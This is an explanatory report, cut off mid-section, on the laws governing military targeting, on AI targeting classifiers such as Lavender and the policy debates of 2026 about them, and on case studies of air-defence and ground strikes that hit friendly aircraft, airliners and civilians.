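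Members of the armed forces are generally lawful targets because of their status, even when they are asleep. The exceptions include medics and anyone who has surrendered. Civilians have protection under Article 51 "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The Protocol does not define direct participation. The ICRC proposed three conditions in its interpretive guidance of 2009:

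- The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- The act causes that harm directly.
- The act is specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another. This depends on the act's objective purpose, not on the person's state of mind.

Planting a bomb on a patrol's route meets all three conditions, but selling the bomber his lunch does not.

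Membership of an armed group is more contentious. In the ICRC's view, a member loses protection only while he has a continuous combat function, meaning that his lasting role is to fight. The United States takes a broader view, under which belonging to a hostile armed group can be enough. A group's full-time cook might therefore be a lawful target under the US view but not the ICRC's, so the same classifier can have different error rates under each. The 90 per cent precision reported for Lavender counted anyone with a link to Hamas as a correct identification, so the share of those flagged who had a continuous combat function may be much lower.

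### The doubt rule

In case of doubt, Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian, and Article 52 requires an attacker to presume that the enemy is not using a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, for military action.

The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption that a person is a civilian. If the slightest doubt were enough, an army could hardly ever attack a fighter out of uniform. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops. The ICRC's guidance rejects the standard of a criminal trial and instead uses the level of certainty that people can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. In its 2003 judgment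 in the Galić case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker with the information available could reasonably have believed that the person was a combatant.

The United States long resisted a presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no such legal presumption, and argued that one might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to mix with civilians. The manual still prohibited attacks based on merely hypothetical or speculative grounds.

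In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its earlier position and revised the manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brings the American position much closer to the Protocol, but "indicates" is imprecise, and the manual does not assign it a percentage.

The presumption of civilian status matters for classifiers because their data are often incomplete. If the only information about a man is that his phone is off, he remains a civilian in law. Designers who add points to a threat score for every unknown value reverse the presumption, unless they can show that the value is missing more often for fighters than for other people.

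### Everything feasible

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. An attacker therefore cannot rely on an earlier classification if new evidence contradicts it.

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage where an error could put a civilian on the target list. These stages include choosing the classification method and the features, classifying each person, and then finding that person. Otherwise, an army could carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, then order pilots to fly so high that they cannot tell it from nearby civilian factories. On this reading, much of the duty falls on the people who select features and thresholds long before an officer sees a name.

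As a first precaution, Wolf proposes measuring how often the chosen features give false positives. If the rate is extremely high and human reviewers do not correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack. If the rate is lower, the army has to consider which improvements are feasible.

"Feasible" usually means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this to mean that a precaution is feasible if its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets. Suppose a better set of features would halve the number of false positives but take longer to compute. If 200 of 1,000 flagged people are harmless, the better set would spare 100 of them. If only 10 are harmless, it would spare 5, and the same delay would be harder to justify.

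This reading could favour an army that creates its own time pressure. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites ASGARD, a prototype that the British Army presented as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. An army with such a system could claim that reviewing each target for an hour is no longer feasible because it would slow everything down. Human Rights Watch argues that a party may not use pressure it created to excuse a failure to take precautions. Wolf's framework leads to a similar result for a different reason, which is that the army must also take feasible precautions when it chooses a fast method. But Wolf would still let the army weigh the loss of speed when it makes that choice.

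### Hostile intent under rules of engagement

Under the US military's 2005 standing rules of engagement, soldiers may use force in self-defence against a person who shows hostile intent, defined as the threat of imminent use of force against US forces or others they protect. A soldier judges intent from the facts known at the time and need not establish that the person belongs to an enemy force. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. When time and circumstances permit, US forces should give a warning and a chance to withdraw.

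The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009), a widely used manual by military lawyers, lists possible signs of hostile intent, including aiming a weapon, flying an attack profile, closing to within weapon range and illuminating a ship with targeting radar. Most of these also appear in the threat-scoring systems described earlier, but the handbook treats them as evidence for a judgement and does not assign them points. It also lists measures that can produce better evidence, such as radio queries, warnings and a change of course to see whether the other side follows.

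The two legal routes suit different kinds of data. A rating built from months of phone records may help establish that a man belongs to an armed group, but it gives little indication of whether he is about to shoot. A fast approach towards a ship may suggest an imminent attack without revealing who is on board. An operator who combines the two routes can treat a man as an imminent threat because of whom he telephoned last month.

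Self-defence sometimes justifies acting on weaker evidence, because a crew that waits too long may lose its ship. The other rules still apply, including the principle of distinction in an armed conflict.

Rules of engagement can also relieve the soldier on the spot of judging conduct. Wolf notes that once commanders have declared a group hostile, soldiers may attack its members as soon as they have positively identified them, even if those members pose no immediate threat. The legal justification for an attack then depends almost entirely on the identification and, if a classifier supplies it, on the classifier's proxies.

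### Can a number express doubt?

A score of 90 does not by itself mean a 90 per cent chance that a person is a lawful target. Wolf treats Lavender's rating of 1 to 100 in one passage as the probability that someone is an operative, but suggests in another that it reflected how many of the chosen features the person showed. These are different quantities. In Wolf's invented example, people with all ten features are targets 90 per cent of the time, while those with nine are targets 75 or 80 per cent of the time, depending on which feature is missing.

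Even a well-calibrated probability may measure something other than what the legal test requires, such as affiliation instead of combat function, or status last month instead of at the moment of attack. It also cannot show whether the attacker has done everything feasible to verify the target. Suppose two people each have a 90 per cent chance of being fighters, and a drone could establish within ten minutes whether the first is a fighter but could not do so for the second. An attacker who strikes both without using the drone has probably broken the verification rule only in the first case.

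There is still a case for explicit numbers, because an army that acts on scores has to set a threshold somewhere, and lawyers can examine it if it is recorded. Whoever sets the threshold chooses how many more civilians to flag in order to find more targets, and leaving that choice unstated does not make it more humane. Wolf wants commanders to quantify false positives and false negatives before they decide what probability is sufficient, but does not propose a figure.

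Human Rights Watch objects to substituting probabilistic outputs for legal assessment. It argues that the law requires qualitative judgements that depend on context, and that officers tend to trust statistical inferences too much. On this view, a threshold would gradually lower the standard of protection as people came to treat a high enough score as permission to attack.

That danger is real, but it is mainly an argument against treating a number as sufficient to permit an attack. A rule that nobody with less than a 95 per cent chance of being a lawful target may be attacked would only set a minimum, excluding the weakest cases and leaving the rest to human judgement. The probability would still have to be accurate for the current population, which is hard to achieve when war has changed everyone's habits. Officers might also come to treat the minimum as sufficient. Governments have so far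 preferred verbal standards to numerical ones. American forces in Iraq had to have "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, and President Obama's 2013 policy for strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present.

### Ban, restrict or improve?

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. The legal tests explain much of its concern about targeting people. A tank is a military objective by its nature and stays one even while its crew sleeps, but a person can gain or lose protection within seconds by surrendering or picking up a weapon. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software, and better accuracy would not resolve that objection.

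Wolf cites the ICRC among those who warn about bias in decision-support systems, and gives an example. If most of the targets in the training data belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another, a model may learn ethnicity as a proxy for being a target. In a place where the civilians also belong to the first group, it will flag them more often. An attack on a civilian flagged this way would be based on ethnicity, which has no bearing on any of the legal tests.

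In June 2026, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The call concerns decision support, since the group campaigns separately for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The moratorium would last until states ensure, among other things, that systems are predictable and explainable and that their speed and scale stay within what users can mentally process. The group's main reasons are that armies field systems faster than anyone can test them and that users cannot see when an output is unreliable. Human Rights Watch does not say precisely when an output becomes the "basis" of a decision, so the moratorium might or might not cover an analyst who receives a name from software and then builds an independent case.

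Other states and scholars argue that the technology can protect civilians. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States claimed that automated target identification could make attacks more accurate, and that autonomous systems could reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. The roboticist Ronald Arkin similarly argues that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Wolf also sees no intrinsic reason why an AI system would produce more false positives than people working alone.

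These arguments are strongest when a sensor can detect the missing information, such as whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel. They are weaker for allegiance and intent, which a sharper image does not show. A robot's ability to wait helps civilians only if its users let it wait, and armies often buy these systems for speed.

### American rules in 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not oblige a person to approve each target. Weapons subject to senior review need approval before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, intended targets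 or operating environment differ enough. The directive also sets testing requirements and exempts some weapons from senior review.

This process largely does not cover software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

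On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which orders an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest version whose contents are certain.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order about the risks of rewriting the policy quickly. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, after which host countries might close their bases to US forces. An adversary might therefore manipulate a hastily fielded system into making such a mistake. If the system's classifier relies on proxies, the adversary could do this by making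 a friendly or civilian object look like a target.

The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April, without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the doctrine, the Pentagon describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisions future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the document does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

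The Pentagon also wants its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Suppliers under such contracts could not add limits stricter than the law, so the unsettled meaning of words such as "doubt" and "feasible" would matter more.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In early September 2026, diplomats in Geneva worked on a draft that would have required a person to verify military targets identified by AI before a strike. American and Russian delegates had that requirement removed, along with wording that systems must operate "predictably" and "reliably", according to a Washington Post report relayed in UNN's *The United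 States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, another Ukrainian account of the Post's report, adds that the deletions took about 15 hours on the last day and that the Post relied on three people familiar with the closed sessions.

Article 57 still applies despite the deletion, so attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. But the article does not expressly require a person to check each target. The deleted clause would have settled whether a person must do so for targets that AI identifies.

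The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. States instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity and cited an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots warned that the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk" (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

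About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

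## Why have air defences fired on friendly and civilian aircraft?

Crews that defend ships and bases often fire under self-defence rules before anyone has established whose aircraft it is. Official inquiries into several such attacks on airliners and friendly jets have reconstructed what the crews saw, what equipment had failed and how long they had to decide. The crews were also trying to avoid failing to fire on an attacker, as had happened on the USS Stark, where 37 people died.

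### USS Stark: a real attack that looked routine

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy took the jet for a Mirage F1 fighter. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) reports that it was later found to be a modified Falcon 50 business jet in civilian markings.

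The Stark's crew had known about the jet for about an hour and had detected its radar. But Iraq was at war with Iran, and Iraqi pilots often flew this way to attack ships trading with Iran and had never hit an American warship, so the officers treated the approach as another such flight. They radioed a warning only at about the time the pilot launched his missiles, left the gun meant to shoot down incoming missiles on standby, and did not fire any weapons.

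Iraq said its pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian ship. The Navy's inquiry faulted the captain and his officers for failing to defend the ship. Commanders afterwards stressed to captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Iran's air force shared the airport with airlines. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the plane and killed all 290 people on board.

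The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, listed the grounds for suspecting the aircraft. It was flying towards the ship from a field where Iran had recently based F-14 fighters, and it did not answer radio warnings. There had also been intelligence warnings of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. The crew labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as was standard for aircraft coming out of Iran. One operator also reported a military transponder signal associated with Iranian F-14s.

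Much of the other evidence pointed to an airliner. The ship's recordings contained a civil transponder code from the Airbus and no military one. Investigators thought the operator had probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his IFF equipment set to the airport's distance while the Airbus flew away from it. The flight was inside a commercial air route, though a few miles from its centre line, and nobody detected a fighter's radar. Most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor. One officer said the aircraft might be commercial, but a crew member who checked a timetable could not match the aircraft, which had left 27 minutes late, to a flight.

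The worst error concerned altitude. Crew members told Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, but the recordings show it climbing steadily at about 380 knots. The ship's Aegis weapon system had measured the altitude correctly, but the large screens in front of Rogers did not display it. Somebody had to call up the altitude on a smaller display and compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

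Fogarty suggested that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment". Later analysts have pointed to a simpler possible explanation, which is compatible with Fogarty's. The system had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a distant US jet that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received the jet's altitude instead of the airliner's.

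Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing a gun battle. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate that was not in the gun battle, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. This suggests that the radar picture could support a different conclusion from the one Rogers reached.

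### The Tornado over Kuwait

The best-documented case in which software labelled the aircraft as hostile dates from the first days of the 2003 Iraq war. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder, and British and American witnesses.

Early on 23 March, local time, two RAF Tornados were returning from Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet. A US Army Patriot battery, a ground unit that shoots down missiles and aircraft, was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The crew's radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired, killing the second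 Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

The Patriot software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they drew on the many types in use around the world. An aircraft descending to land on a line that happened to lead towards the battery met these criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that Iraq's air force never joined the fighting and that no anti-radiation missiles were fired at coalition ground systems. The base rate of the threat was therefore about zero, though nobody could have been sure of that on the third day of air strikes.

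The battery could send queries in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Ground staff had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 before the engines started and found no fault, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. They thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause, and learned that some such failures might produce no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, but their settings did not show whether the transponder was transmitting.

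All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor because it made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have answered in Mode 1 either, and loading the codes would have made no difference.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they did not have the wider air picture that headquarters could share. The board thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The poor link may also explain why they had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation,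 meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion, though a human crew still launched the missile.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their exercises had concentrated on generic threats and included little about Iraq's actual weapons or how to spot false alarms. The Times called the crew inexperienced, while the board called them fully trained. Both can be true if the training left out the problem the crew would face. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

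The software created the deadline when it labelled the Tornado a missile. A crew that sees an aircraft descending towards a friendly base has a reason to keep watching, but a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar has to fire before it arrives. The wrong label therefore left the crew less time to discover the mistake.

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules of engagement. The board criticised those rules as too weak to stop a battery crew from classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile and then engaging it. The Tornado's crew had also followed their instructions, flying at the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but the planners who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. There was a separate procedure for aircraft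 with failed IFF, but the crew did not know that theirs had failed.

### The Navy jet ten days later

The ministry attributed the loss to "unique circumstances", according to FlightGlobal (2004). Before the ministry published that explanation, Patriots had also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, on 2 April 2003, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile.

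In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military automation, describes the sequence. Interference between several Patriot radars standing close together apparently produced a track of a missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers from standby to ready as a precaution, but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready, and the missiles hit White's jet.

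In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that IFF had worked badly, that units shared too little of the air picture, and that the operating method relied too heavily on automation. Engineers had designed that method for heavy missile attacks, in which human approval of each shot might be too slow. In Iraq, the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles in about a month, while coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties.

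Because friendly sorties far outnumbered missiles, even a very low error rate could make a large share of engagements mistakes. If the software had mistaken only one in 10,000 of the 41,000 sorties for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, against nine real missiles. The Patriots engaged the nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 2 of their 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly, even though they shot down only 2 of 41,000 flights by mistake.

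### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 a Revolutionary Guards air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had left Tehran minutes earlier, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours before, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, in revenge for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran's air defences were on high alert for a counterattack, possibly with cruise missiles, but the authorities had left the airspace open and other airliners had taken off that morning.

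Iran's accident investigation board published its final report in March 2021. By its account, the crew of a Tor-M1, a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle, had moved the vehicle without realigning it with north. The resulting error was more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran's main airport seemed to be approaching the city from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. Less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, he fired without the permission his orders required. He fired again about half a minute later.

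The alignment error explains only part of the mistake. Turning a radar picture through 100 degrees changes an aircraft's apparent bearing and course, but not its height, speed or distance. The Boeing was climbing like a departing airliner, whereas a cruise missile normally flies low to avoid radar. The Boeing was also on its assigned route with its transponder working. Air traffic controllers could have identified it within seconds, but the operator could not reach anyone who could ask them.

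Outsiders could not test the Iranian account properly. A Canadian government team that examined the case in June 2021 found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, and accepted that the operator had probably misidentified the aircraft. It criticised Iran for giving too little evidence for its explanation and saying little about the senior officials who had kept the airspace open. Nothing Iran published suggests that software classified the airliner as a missile.

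### USS Gettysburg

A US Navy cruiser made a similar mistake after the Navy had studied the Vincennes for more than three decades. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were approaching the carrier Harry S. Truman to land. The Washington Times (2025) reported that they were part of a wave of jets returning from a raid on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out.

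The cruiser's crew thought the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles, and they had reason to expect some. The Houthis had responded to the raid sooner than the Americans anticipated. Around that time, the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). On that assumption, anything still flying towards the ships was hostile, and the jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown".

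The Navy jets should have appeared as friendly to the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot one down. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed intermittently for weeks, sometimes showing stale data or failing to link a reply to the right track. The sailors on watch did not know it was failing that night, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, a radio network on which aircraft and ships share their positions, is a separate way to recognise friendly aircraft, but it had gone down for about three hours earlier that night and performed badly even when it was up.

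Other sources of information were also weak at the time. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the launches because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser. The radar aircraft overhead had a fault. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing, and that sailors in the combat information centre did not understand when the strike aircraft would leave and return. The Gettysburg had not helped plan the raid and had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

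Correct information was available elsewhere in the strike group. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time the group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on what others had called a cruise missile, and then someone said on the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The delay alone did not cause the second launch, because both missiles had left by 11:26. But the Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet, and the strike group gave no order to protect it during those minutes.

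Investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the attack, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They blamed the cruiser's captain most, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also faulted sailors throughout the chain of command for not speaking up and for relying too much on the ship's technology. This overreliance was unusual because the equipment never labelled the jets as missiles. The crew trusted it to show friendly aircraft as friendly, and when it didn't, they mistook the jets for missiles.

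Public accounts differ on how much the equipment was to blame. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only poor joint training, a failure to challenge decisions aboard the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, although it also mentions the IFF malfunction. The War Zone quotes passages of the investigation that include the faulty IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances, and officials said that the IFF problem affected other ships too. The faults left the jets without a friendly label, and the crew then inferred that an unlabelled aircraft was a missile.

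### Kuwait, March 2026

Three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran. All six crew members survived. US Central Command attributed the losses to friendly fire from Kuwaiti air defences (Jennings, 2026, *Update*). The Congressional Research Service also counts the three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to figures cited in September by Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*.

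At least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible for shooting down the US F-15s, people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). If so, a pilot may have made the identification. Norsk Luftvern's commentary, published on 3 March, a day after the shootdown, blames degraded IFF, autonomous engagement by overloaded defences and poor coordination between allies, and presents these as a pattern going back to 1987. If a fighter pilot fired, autonomous engagement by a ground system cannot be part of the explanation. The commentary seems to have fitted the event to earlier cases.

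Iranian state television offered a different explanation in June. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) describes its interview with three men who said they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American camp, and that the confusion led a Kuwaiti pilot to shoot at the F-15Es. The men hid their faces and said their mission took place on the second day of the war, but the F-15Es went down on the morning of the third, Kuwaiti time. Real enemy jets entering Kuwait could plausibly cause such a mistake, but this intrusion has not been independently confirmed.

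No official inquiry into the shootdown appears to be public, but the US Army has investigated an attack that its defences missed in Kuwait the day before. An Iranian drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba shortly before 10 a.m. on 1 March and killed six soldiers, according to *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. Radar had not detected the drone. About 20 minutes before the strike, loudspeakers had announced an "all clear", and the soldiers had taken off their helmets and other protective gear.

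When the F-15Es appeared about 21 hours later, defenders in Kuwait therefore had a recent example of what a missed attacker could do. It is not known whether the drone strike influenced whoever fired.

### How pressure changes a crew's judgement

A missing IFF reply is strong evidence of a threat only when friendly aircraft nearly always reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 100 approaching tracks is a missile, that missiles never reply, and that 1 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to. A track with no reply then has about a 50 per cent chance of being a missile. If an IFF fault raises the share of friendly aircraft with no reply to 20 per cent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The Gettysburg's watchstanders could not allow for the fault, because the screen looks the same in both cases and nobody had told them about it. The Patriot's criteria could not allow for a fault either,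 if they treated every missing reply alike.

Radio silence has the same weakness. Flight 655 did not answer the Vincennes, but its pilots could not hear most of the calls and had no particular reason to think the others were meant for them. The ship's crew could therefore infer very little about the pilots' intentions from the lack of an answer.

Recent attacks also make a crew expect another, and to some extent they should, because a ship that has just come under missile fire faces a higher base rate of attack than one in a quiet sea. But a higher chance of attack does not make an airliner less likely to be flying its usual route, or change a reading of climb or descent. The Vincennes' crew went wrong when their expectation changed what they reported seeing. The Stark's officers erred in the other direction. After months of harmless Iraqi flights, they expected another and discounted a fighter's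 radar. Later crews feared repeating that mistake.

Many safeguards depend on the same equipment, so they can fail together. The Tornado's suspected power fault disabled its IFF reply and, apparently, the cockpit warning that would have led the crew to use the lost-IFF procedure. The Patriot battery was missing communications equipment, which cut its crew off from the wider air picture, made advice harder to get, and may have kept the Mode 1 codes from reaching them. Together, these two faults disabled most of the protections a friendly aircraft had against a Patriot. Similarly, a failed message left the operator who fired at flight 752 without permission or a second opinion.

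Self-defence rules add pressure to act quickly, because a crew that fires too late may die. How sure a crew should be before firing depends partly on what else the target might be. The attack on the Stark killed 37 people, and the Vincennes killed 290 when it shot down an airliner. If a crew counts only lives and must either fire at once or take the hit, these death tolls imply that firing at a possible airliner saves lives on average only when the chance of an attack exceeds 290 / (290 + 37), or about 89 per cent. If the missile would instead kill 350 sailors, the threshold falls to about 45 per cent. For a possible friendly jet with a crew of two, and 37 sailors at risk, it is about 5 per cent.

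These figures are crude, since a defender may be able to stop the missile later, and soldiers may not value their own lives and strangers' lives equally. But they show why one firing threshold cannot suit both a battlefield and a commercial air route. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting, which was valuable in at least two of the cases. With a few more seconds, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado, and another look at flight 655's altitude would have shown that it was still climbing.

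### Which errors came from software?

| Case | What the equipment indicated | What people did | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Correct altitude, speed and civil code | Reported a descending fighter and fired | 3 min 40 s |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile (wrong) | Accepted the label and fired | About 1 min |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile (false track) | Readied the launchers; the system fired | Seconds once launchers were ready |
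| Flight 752, 2020 | Real aircraft, wrong direction | Judged it a missile and fired without permission | Under 1 min |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | "Unknown" instead of friendly | Judged the jets missiles and fired | Enough, according to investigators |

Automated classification produced the hostile label only in the two Patriot cases. The Vincennes shootdown was mainly a human error, made more likely by a display that didn't show the trend in altitude. The Flight 752 and Gettysburg cases involved both faulty or badly set-up equipment and a human decision about what the track was. The Kuwaiti case can't yet be classified.

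Blaming either the software or the operators can hide decisions made much earlier. The crew that shot down the Tornado approved a wrong classification, but other people had written the broad criteria, sent the battery into the field without its communications equipment and taught the crew to trust the system. The crew had a minute to decide based on a symbol and an unanswered query, with hardly any independent evidence for rejecting the classification.

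## How have strikes on the ground hit the wrong people and buildings?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Forces attacking targets on the ground often have much longer. American forces watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours before they destroyed it, and the military label on a school in the Iranian city of Minab was years out of date when missiles hit the building. The extra time did not lead anyone to overturn the first identification in either case. AI's role differs from case to case, and there is little public evidence about it for most of them.

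### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard. The strike killed the driver, aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the military had intelligence that the local branch of Islamic State would use a white Corolla in another attack. White Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul, so the description did little to narrow the search.

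Analysts began following Ahmadi's car after it stopped at a building they associated with the group. New York Times reporters later concluded that it was the home of Ahmadi's boss, where he had picked up a laptop. During the day he drove colleagues around, visited a police station to ask about handing out food, and filled containers with water at his office because his neighbourhood was short of it. The Americans mistook the containers for explosives. A full 20-litre container weighs 20 kilograms, so from above, men loading water look much like men loading a bomb.

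The long surveillance may have made the error more likely. Suppose an analyst who expects a bomb finds 10 per cent of ordinary stops suspicious. The chance that at least one stop looks suspicious is 57 per cent after 8 stops (1 − 0.9⁸) and 81 per cent after 16. Watching for longer helps only if the analyst also counts each unremarkable stop as evidence that the driver is harmless.

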